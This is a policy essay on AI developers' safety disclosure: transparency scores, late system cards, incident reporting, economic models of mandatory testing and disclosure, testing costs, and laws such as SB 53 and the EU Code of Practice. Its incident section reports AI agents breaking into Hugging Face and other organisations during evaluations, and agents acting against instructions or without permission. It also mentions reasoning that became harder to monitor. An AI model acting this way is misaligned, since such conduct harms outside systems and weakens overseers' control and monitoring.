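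Some of the decline is still real. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Changes in the indicators could plausibly explain the small drops, but they are a less convincing explanation for Meta, which submitted its own report and still fell from 60 to 31. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but it left them out in 2025.

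Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with safety evidence, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean it disclosed 95% of what a regulator needs to know. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish safety test results but say little about their testing methods. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't rule out that a model did well because it was trained on the questions.

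Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, their customers and critics act more like a regulator who only passes or fails companies than one who rewards every improvement.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) focuses more directly on safety. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F. Anthropic came first overall with a C+. The table shows three of the index's six areas and whether each company answered the institute's questionnaire.

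| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Current harms | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | C− | No |
| xAI | D− | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | No |

All three leaders now document tests on helpful-only models, which Google hadn't done for Gemini 1.5. No company had run a trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do something dangerous, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Five of nine companies answered the index's questionnaire in 2026, down slightly from five of eight for the previous edition (Fortune, 2025). xAI failed to reply in 2026 for the first time since the index began.

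The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. The information-sharing grade combines incident reporting with lobbying and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

The grades allow a rough check on whether companies that disclose little have less safe models. The current-harms grade depends partly on outsiders' tests, which a company can't hide. Companies that disclose little mostly do badly on it too, but Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than Meta while disclosing less. This is partly because the reviewers held harms to children against Meta. An observer who assumed the worst about every company that discloses little would have misranked Z.ai and Alibaba, at least on everyday harms. The grades are much weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities,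 which outsiders have fewer tests for.

Developers have published promises more readily than results. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, and nine of the policies included conditions for halting a deployment. Developers use these policies to describe what they intend to do if a test goes badly, and they can change the policies later. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

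### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, leading developers sometimes launched a model before publishing any account of its safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, calling it experimental, and published a model card on April 16. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it wouldn't write a system card because the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and its model card on August 20.

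Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report when they launch a frontier model, so a late system card from one of the biggest American companies would now be a legal problem as well as a reputational one. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on the day it began the rollout.

Missing cards are still common elsewhere, and not only among the Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis examined. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators for anything about child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections that explicitly discussed child safety and abuse material. The study notes that a company without a card may still have safeguards.

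### Who spoke first in 2026

System cards mostly contain results that developers planned to collect. Incidents are a harder test of candour because nobody wanted them to happen.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Better monitoring might have closed that four-day gap, but a stronger incentive to be honest wouldn't have, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to disclose. OpenAI published its report on August 26, alongside outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

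Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches went back to April, so Anthropic disclosed them up to four months later, though before anyone else did. How much of that delay counts as concealment depends on when its staff found the breaches. The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or made it worry about how silence would look if someone else found out, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

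The clearest delay involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The developer learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. A developer needs some time to establish what happened, but a government can't protect a system from a problem it doesn't know about. Google confirmed its incident after the press had reported it.

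These cases suggest that a regulator who waited for developers to come forward would often have heard from someone else first, or heard weeks late, though they don't show that developers hide everything. In every incident with known victims, someone outside the company could have noticed. When a coding agent reaches a forbidden server inside its own company, no outsider is in a position to notice.

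### Bad news that developers published themselves

OpenAI disclosed an unfavourable finding about Astra before releasing it. On August 7, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. On September 1, it placed Astra at that level, the first of its models to reach it, and it began the rollout two days later.

But a Critical rating is only partly bad news. Regulators learn from it that the model could do serious damage in the wrong hands, while customers and investors learn that the model is extremely capable. OpenAI would also have found it hard to keep Astra's abilities secret, since skilled users would soon have discovered them. Company managers volunteer bad earnings forecasts in similar circumstances.

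OpenAI's disclosure that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor is better evidence of candour, because that would not attract customers. Another example is its statement to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside tests related to internal deployment.

The institute responded by recommending that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. It made no such recommendation to the companies that had told it nothing. These expert readers made the same mistake as experimental subjects who aren't suspicious enough of silence. The answer did OpenAI little harm, since the panel ranked it first for risk assessment. Still, a company lawyer comparing the nine sets of recommendations could reasonably conclude that leaving that question blank is safer.

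Although Alibaba got a D for information sharing, the reviewers praised it for being open about its models' tendency to act against their instructions. They also said that it had properly dealt with an incident in which an agent acted without permission.

The leading American AI companies publish some findings that hurt them and many that outsiders would soon discover, so the prediction that bad news stays hidden is too strong for capability results, at least at these companies. The prediction is more accurate for details that would let someone challenge a result, such as test prompts and the reasons for a threshold. Public evidence can't show whether it holds for incidents that never become known outside the company.

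### Incidents missing from the sample

The incidents discussed here all became public, so the sample excludes any that developers successfully hid. This makes it a bad guide to how honest developers are.

Suppose developers have 100 serious incidents in a year and voluntarily disclose 20 of them. If outsiders discover 10% of the other 80, or 8, the public knows about 28 incidents, and developers were the first to disclose 71% of those. A newspaper could truthfully report that developers disclosed most known incidents, even though they hid 80 of the 100.

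If outsiders are worse at finding things, developers look better. In general, if developers volunteer a share d of incidents and outsiders find a share p of the rest, then

share of known incidents that developers disclosed first = d ÷ (d + (1 − d) × p).

| Incidents developers volunteer | Hidden incidents outsiders find | Known incidents developers disclosed first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 71% |
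| 20% | 2% | 93% |
| 80% | 50% | 89% |

The developers in the second row hide 80% of their incidents and appear more forthcoming than those in the third row, who hide 20%. (The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that developers speak before outsiders find anything.)

Incident counts have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The rise could reflect more accidents, more users or more reporting. A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has recently averaged over 300 incidents a month, nearly as many as the database recorded in all of 2025. The totals therefore depend heavily on what each tracker counts and which sources it uses.

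The transparency scores have a milder version of the same problem. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13, and the companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those that didn't. The average of 41 therefore combines cooperative companies with prominent ones that the researchers chose to include anyway, so it isn't an estimate for the industry.

A regulator could better estimate the share of incidents a developer discloses by checking how many of the incidents found independently by outsiders the developer had already reported. If outsiders found ten and the developer had reported two of them, that would suggest a disclosure rate of about 20%. This estimate would probably be too high, because outsiders mostly notice incidents that reach their own systems, and developers have more reason to report those. To correct it, the regulator would need a random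 sample of the developer's internal logs.

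## Getting evidence produced when testing is costly

A duty to disclose safety evidence can't reveal the results of tests that nobody ran. Kolt and colleagues warn that it may even deter developers from testing.

### Why a disclosure duty can discourage testing

In a hypothetical example, half of all new models are safe and half are dangerous, and nobody, including the developer, can tell them apart without a test. The more likely a model is to be safe, the more widely the regulator lets its developer sell it. A model proved safe earns its developer $100 million, a model proved dangerous earns nothing, and an untested model earns $50 million. The test costs $10 million and always gives the right answer. A developer can run it in secret and can't prove that it hasn't.

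If developers must disclose every test result and they comply, a developer that tests has an even chance of earning $100 million or nothing. Its expected earnings are $50 million, or $40 million after paying $10 million for the test. A developer that doesn't test earns $50 million, so no developer tests.

Without the duty, developers would start to test. While nobody tests, the regulator assumes that a silent developer knows nothing, and allows it $50 million. A developer that secretly tests can earn $100 million by disclosing a good result, and can still earn $50 million by staying silent about a bad one. It earns $75 million on average, or $65 million after paying for the test. As more developers test, silence more often hides a bad result. Once they all test, the regulator knows that every silent developer has a dangerous model and allows it nothing. The regulator couldn't tell a developer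 that stopped testing from one with a bad result, so they all continue.

The developers now average $40 million each, $10 million less than under the duty. The regulator can tell every dangerous model from every safe one, whereas under the duty it knew nothing about any of them. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described this paradox for sellers of ordinary products: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." It can arise even if testing is free, because a developer under the duty would then average $50 million whether it tested or not, and the regulator couldn't count on it to test.

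Voluntary disclosure works this well only when tests are cheap. When no other developer tests, a secret test raises a developer's average earnings by $25 million before subtracting the cost of the test, so a test that costs more than that isn't worth running. When everyone tests, a developer that stops loses $50 million, so universal testing can continue as long as a test costs less than that.

| Cost of the test | With a disclosure duty | Without one |
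|---|---|---|
| Below $25 million | Nobody tests | Everyone tests |
| $25–50 million | Nobody tests | Either everyone or nobody tests |
| Above $50 million | Nobody tests | Nobody tests |

*Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) finds the same three ranges for products whose quality varies continuously. If the best product is worth $1 more than the worst, all firms test when a test costs less than 12.5 cents, and none do when it costs more than 50 cents. Between those prices, either outcome can persist, with all firms testing or none.

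### Buyers, prices and liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared mandatory and voluntary disclosure for consumer products. In their model, each firm sells a different product and doesn't know how much harm the product will do to buyers unless it tests. Testing costs some firms more than others, and a firm that tests can prove what it finds. Buyers know how harmful products are in general, but can't see whether a particular firm has tested. They buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect. The government can enforce a disclosure duty but doesn't tell firms what to test.

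When firms aren't liable for harm, testing is more valuable to them without a disclosure duty, so more of them test. Without the duty, they can hide bad results, and firms that don't test earn less because buyers suspect them of hiding something. Some firms test even with the duty, unlike the developers in the example, because knowing how harmful their product is helps them choose a better price.

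The duty to disclose makes better use of existing test results, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to produce more of them. Polinsky and Shavell use invented numbers to show that either advantage can be larger. In their example, 90% of buyers value a product at 5 and the rest at 7, and the product causes harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the other half. Welfare in the table is the value buyers get from the product, minus the harm and the cost of testing.

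| Share of products with the lower harm | Firms that test, with the duty | Firms that test, without it | Welfare with the duty | Welfare without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Those with low costs | Those with low costs | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 25% | None | Those with low costs | 0.150 | 0.163 |

In the first row, the same firms test with or without the duty to disclose, so its only effect is to steer buyers away from the more harmful products. In the second, no firm tests under the duty. Without the duty, some firms test, find that their product does less harm, and sell it to people who would otherwise have avoided it. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple rule for predicting which regime is better, and their paper doesn't measure how often disclosure duties have deterred firms from testing.

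They then make firms liable. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Firms take the required care and never pay, so the results are the same as without liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't mind the risk, and requiring disclosure makes no difference. Firms still have a reason to test, because they can use the result to predict how much compensation they will owe and set their price.

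### When the harm falls on bystanders

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers pay more for safer products because they are the ones who get hurt. A company that uses an AI model to write code loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. If all the harm fell on bystanders, buyers would pay as much for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and proof of safety would earn the developer nothing. The developer in the example earns more from a safe model only because a regulator restricts the others. Where no regulator can do that, there is less testing for a disclosure duty to discourage, because developers test only for other reasons, such as improving the product or protecting their reputation.

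Strict liability could in principle give developers a reason to test even when buyers don't care about the damage a model might cause. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would want to know about it before release. But companies can't pay more than they own, and courts may not make them pay even that much.

Take the earlier developer that stood to gain $200 million by launching in May instead of July, with a 2% chance of causing $30 billion of damage and a bill of only $1 billion if it did. Suppose that a $20 million test would detect the danger half the time, and that the developer would then delay the launch to remove it. There is a 1% chance that the test finds a real danger. If it does, the developer saves $800 million, so the test is worth $8 million to the developer and it doesn't run it. The test would be worth $298 million to society as a whole, because a detected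 danger saves $29.8 billion. (These numbers are invented too.)

A negligence rule would encourage testing only if courts treated a failure to test as careless. Polinsky and Shavell consider only care in making the product.

Harm to bystanders also changes which test results matter most. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that buyers learn of more favorable results. A regulator trying to prevent a disaster mainly needs the unfavorable ones. Voluntary disclosure reveals those only indirectly, when so many developers test that the regulator can infer from a developer's silence that its model is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for voluntary disclosure is therefore weaker for AI than for products such as kitchen appliances.

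### Adding a testing duty

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a disclosure duty would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. Requiring testing is an attempt at that control. If the law in the $100 million example required both testing and disclosure, developers would average $40 million, as they do when a cheap test is voluntary. But they would also test if the test cost $40 million, a price at which voluntary testing might never start, or $60 million, at which it certainly wouldn't. Whether such an expensive test is worth requiring depends on the damage it prevents.

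A testing duty can sometimes work without a disclosure duty. If every test gives a clear result, unraveling leads developers to disclose their results without being required to. If some tests are inconclusive, developers with bad results can pretend to have none, as in Dye's model. Suppose that of 100 developers, 40 learn that their models are safe, 40 learn that theirs are dangerous, and 20 get no clear answer, though half of those 20 have safe models. The 40 with safe results disclose them, so the regulator faces 60 silent developers, 10 of whom have safe models, and can't tell which of the 60 have dangerous ones. Adding a disclosure duty lets it separate the 40 developers who know their models are dangerous from the 20 unclear cases.

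The regulator can also encourage testing by being stricter with untested models. With a disclosure duty, the developer in the example gains from any test that costs less than $50 million minus what it would earn from an untested model. If it would earn $45 million from an untested model, it would run tests costing less than $5 million. If the regulator refused all untested models, the developer would run tests costing up to $50 million. But half of the untested models are safe, so a regulator without a firm rule might give in to pressure to let them through.

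Both approaches require someone to decide which tests count. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules under which bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to fire but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer under similar rules would run the listed tests but could still avoid an unlisted one for fear of having to disclose the result. The literature survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) cites a model in which firms that must disclose one aspect of quality improve that aspect and neglect others.

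In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a Cisco executive says that if every company scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training their models on it. A law that named a particular benchmark could therefore require a test that soon gave the regulator very little information.

Requiring tests can also make products safer. Suppose $5 million of extra work would raise the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 70%. The work raises the developer's expected earnings by $20 million if everyone tests, but by nothing if nobody does, because the regulator can't see the improvement. Golding gives an example in which required testing leads firms to raise average quality by 25 cents, on the scale where the best product was originally worth $1 more than the worst. Society gains about 3 cents per product if the test costs 20 cents, but loses about 2 cents if it costs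 25.

### Testing in the open and in secret

A milder rule would let developers choose their tests but make them show the regulator which ones they run. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, show how this could backfire. In their model, a sender decides how thoroughly to investigate something, such as a product's safety, and then whether to pay a certifier to prove the findings. A receiver responds in proportion to the quality it expects.

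If the receiver can watch the investigation, the sender doesn't investigate. In the $100 million example, testing would earn the developer $50 million on average, before paying for the test. The developer can earn the same $50 million without testing if the regulator can see that it has no results to hide. When testing is secret, the developer can't show this, and it is tempted to test in the hope of a good result. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that the receiver never does better by watching, and does worse if the sender would have investigated in secret.

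Regulators need to know how many tests a developer ran to judge whether it has reported only the best results. The receiver in the model can be better off not knowing, but it has no power to require a test or refuse an untested product. A regulator with either power can inspect the testing records without giving developers a reason to stop testing.

Whitmeyer and Zhang also find that the receiver can benefit when certification is costly, even though charging people to prove what they already know makes them disclose less. This can happen because a sender in their model can also get a certificate showing that it knows nothing. If certificates were free in the $100 million example, no developer would test, because it could earn $50 million by skipping the test and proving that it had no result, compared with $40 million from testing.

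If a certificate costs $24 million, a developer that tests buys one only when the result is good, which is half the time. It earns $28 million on average, which is $50 million minus $10 million for the test and an average of $12 million for the certificate. A developer that proves it hasn't tested always pays the fee and earns $26 million, so testing is now better. Any fee between $20 million and $30 million would get every developer to test. Above $30 million, developers might all skip testing and disclose nothing, and above $80 million they certainly would.

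In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When learning the exact quality costs about 0.03, the sender investigates only if the certification fee is between 0.1 and 0.4.

I doubt that AI regulators should raise certification fees on this basis, because a developer could hardly prove that it had never run a particular test. Polinsky and Shavell assume that outside auditors can't certify that a test was never run. The more useful lesson is that a regulator shouldn't treat developers better for showing that they didn't test.

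Senders in this model also learn only whether the result is good enough to certify, even if testing is very cheap. *Test Design*, a 2019 paper by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, similarly concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the information, and that a higher pass mark could make the market more efficient. A testing duty may therefore need to specify how detailed the results must be and what counts as a pass.

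### What tests cost in 2026

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for evaluating AI agents. The prices cover model and processor use and, where it applies, automated grading.

| Test | What one evaluation involves | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent does a set of general assistant tasks | Not given | $8–2,829 |
| RE-Bench | One agent does seven AI research tasks | 56–336 hours | $140–840 |
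| MLE-bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | 1,800 hours | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers | 240 hours | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models take nine benchmarks | Not given | About $40,000 |

These prices mostly cover a single run, whose result can be misleading. On the τ-bench benchmark, success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed in all eight runs. Running everything eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

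These tests all measure general ability, and tests of dangerous abilities can need more expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

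Hugging Face's figures exclude staff costs, but RE-Bench gives some idea of the labour involved. Human experts made 71 attempts at its tasks to provide a comparison with the agents. At up to eight hours each, that is as much as 568 hours of skilled work, or about 14 weeks for one person, not counting the time spent designing the tasks.

Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. Running nine benchmarks eight times costs $36,000, less than 0.1% of that, so computing costs alone can't explain why a big developer hasn't tested its model. The delay and the possibility of a damaging result probably matter more. In the $100 million example, even a $36,000 test would be unattractive under a disclosure duty, because on average the gains from good results exactly offset the losses from bad ones. In Polinsky and Shavell's more realistic model, a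 result has some value to the firm even if the firm must disclose it, so such a small cost would rarely prevent a test. A disclosure duty is therefore most likely to discourage tests where a bad result would hurt the developer much more than a good one would help it.

Outside testers have tighter limits. Hugging Face reports that academic groups and AI safety institutes now run into budget problems before technical ones. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks with a new model and often share a single connection with capped usage.

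Tests can also harm bystanders. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, so the cost of a dangerous-capability test should include containing the model. A requirement to test that did not also require containment could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Who should pay for the tests and run them

The developer is the obvious party to pay for testing, since it profits from the release and can give its own staff full access to the model. But it will spend no more than the tests are worth to it, which in the earlier example was $8 million of a total benefit of $298 million. It also has a reason to choose tests it expects to pass. Hiring outsiders adds new expertise, though they may be lenient with a developer to keep its business.

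Alternatively, the government could charge all developers a levy and let the regulator choose the tests and the testers. A developer would owe the same amount however many tests its model went through, so it couldn't save money by skipping one. A levy based on revenue would also let large companies pay for testing small companies' models. However, the regulator would be spending developers' money rather than its own, so it might order tests of little value.

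Making tests free isn't enough if the developer can still refuse them. Under the disclosure duty in the $100 million example, the developer gains nothing by taking a free test, so the levy would have to come with a testing duty or a right for the regulator to test the model itself. Subsidies work better when disclosure is voluntary. If a test costs $30 million, developers may all decline to run it, but a subsidy of slightly more than $5 million would make it worthwhile for each of them to test in secret.

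A taxpayer-funded state institute has no customers to please, and it sees the results itself, so the developer can't hide them. But it still needs access to the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is part of the reason for short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks. If he is right, a legal right of access would help an institute more than a bigger budget.

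| Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Full access to the model | Spends too little and prefers tests it will pass |
| Developers, through a levy | Regulator | Skipping a test saves the developer nothing | Regulator may order too many tests |
| Taxpayers | State institute | Government sees the results directly | Depends on access and on the public budget |

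Insurers might also arrange testing. Dranove and Jin recount how American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 that tested electrical devices for a fee and later became Underwriters Laboratories. The insurers wanted to know which devices were dangerous because they paid for the fires. They would have the same interest in AI models only if they covered a large share of the damage, and a $30 billion disaster might be more than they were willing to insure.

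Whoever pays for testing could save money by sharing results. According to Hugging Face, developers, academics, auditors and journalists all pay to run much the same tests, because each publishes a score without the detailed records that others could reuse. It estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all known methods of shortening tests. A regulator that owned the results could share those records with other testers and withhold any that would help an attacker.

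## Writing the legal duty to disclose before release

By December 2026, legislators drafting a duty to require testing, disclosure or both had several examples to follow or avoid. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national duty but is still a bill.

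The AI Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, whose chapter on severe risks appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must still comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has refused, so it must show by other means that it complies. Under EU guidelines, companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

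### Which developers and models it covers

A drafter needs a test that a developer can apply before it knows how dangerous its model will be. These laws use the amount of computation used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many.

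A fixed threshold can eventually cover too many models. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the text, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold or let developers contest it quickly.

The threshold can also cover too few models if better methods let someone train a dangerous one with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, "increase" its threshold but not lower it. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that fell below the threshold.

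Most drafters also want to spare small companies. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers that had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, so those duties would not apply to a startup that had spent $4 billion on a model and earned $100 million. The FRONTIER Act would treat that startup as a "large" developer, because it defines the term as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. But the definition would still exclude a laboratory that had spent $4 billion and sold nothing, even if it used a very capable model for its own research.

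A revenue test can defeat a duty to act before release, as another bill shows. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). It would apply only if training the system cost over $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. A new model has no earnings from the prior year, so the bill wouldn't cover it on launch day.

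The duty also depends on how the law defines the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". If 200,000 fraudsters each used a model to steal $10,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, but it would probably not count. The EU Code and SB 53 both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU Code also covers harmful manipulation.

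### What the developer has to file

The Code's model report is the most demanding of these documents. The developer must give "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

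Several other items in the report address weaknesses that researchers found in voluntary system cards. The developer must file "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", which makes it harder to run many tests and report only the best results. It must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities, as Bowen and colleagues recommended. It must also describe how it ran and scored each test, what access the testers had, and how it expects its models to change over the next six months.

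The Code also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) can interpret the results for itself. If 10% of the transcripts showed worrying behaviour, five random samples would include at least one only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If 1% did, five samples would include one about 5% of the time, and the AI Office would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, so the first five are best understood as a way to decide where to investigate further.

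SB 53 requires much less. A developer's report on a new model must give basic facts such as the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The law doesn't require transcripts or a test-by-test account, so a report could comply and still leave out the details someone would need to challenge a result.

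The FRONTIER Act lies between the two. Its report would have to cover "each assessment of catastrophic risk" and the results, but only for assessments made under the developer's own safety framework, the published document that explains how it manages severe risks. If an engineer ran a test outside the framework and got an alarming result, the developer might not have to include it.

An accurate report can still mislead. The FRONTIER Act would make it illegal for a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" about any subject the report must cover, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If such a rule had applied to a developer that reported only how much better its new model followed instructions, and omitted that the model had become harder to monitor, a prosecutor could have argued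 that the report was misleading.

These are mostly duties to disclose. Only the Code goes far towards a duty to test. It requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, normally with independent outside evaluators. A signatory can do without the outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

In California the developer chooses its own tests, writes them into its framework and must then follow it. Kodama and Chen note that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The fine gives the framework some force but also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A company that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken the law, even though it could have complied by promising and running only five. The FRONTIER Act would limit how little developers can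 promise by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

### Who receives it and what the public sees

Under the Code, the AI Office gets the model report "without redactions", except where national security law requires them. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication would help people assess or reduce the risk. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer publishes its report and may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it says what kind of material it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

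The California regulator doesn't automatically receive the redacted parts. The FRONTIER Act would fix that by requiring the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy. It would also let a developer postpone publication when it first releases a model to customers who must keep it confidential for security reasons, as long as the under secretary has the report by the time of that release.

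Evidence can also reach a regulator through employees, who are perhaps the only route when only thirty people know about an incident. SB 53 protects California staff who work on risk if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger to the public. EU law has offered comparable protection since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an online tool for such reports. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report incidents, but it wouldn't protect employees who used it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists this lack of protection among the bill's main faults.

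### Evidence before release, or a document on the day

All these rules sound like duties to disclose before release. Their operative words mostly allow the developer to file on launch day.

SB 53 requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it began the rollout, which is enough to satisfy such a clause but left regulators no time to read the card and object before the release.

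The Code sets the deadline at "by the time they place a model on the market". It allows the developer to be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain the developer's reasons for going ahead and anything that changes the wider picture of AI risk, but it doesn't have to include the test results. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument that the model is safe, without the evidence for it, for up to three weeks after customers start using the model.

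The evidence must at least exist by launch, because signatories have to complete the full risk assessment first. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. Outside evaluators may therefore know about a problem a month before the AI Office does. The only document that signatories must complete well before launch is their general safety framework, which they have to confirm at least two weeks ahead. It contains no results for the new model.

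China is the exception. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required companies to assess the safety of publicly available services that could sway opinion and to register with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before launching a chatbot to the public. The assessment deals mainly with prohibited content and less with weapons or loss of control. The filings are confidential, so the government may have received safety results from Chinese developers even though they publish almost none.

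A Western legislature that wanted the regulator to see the evidence before release would need to change "before, or concurrently with" to a fixed number of days before release, and decide how much delay the extra safety justifies.

### Who checks the filing

California passed two laws on AI verification in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have anything verified. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to act on their selection and regulation, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework". The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state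 registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. If someone sued over an injury or damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators removed that clause. It could have protected companies that found a lenient certifier, but without it a developer gains little from certification except reputation.

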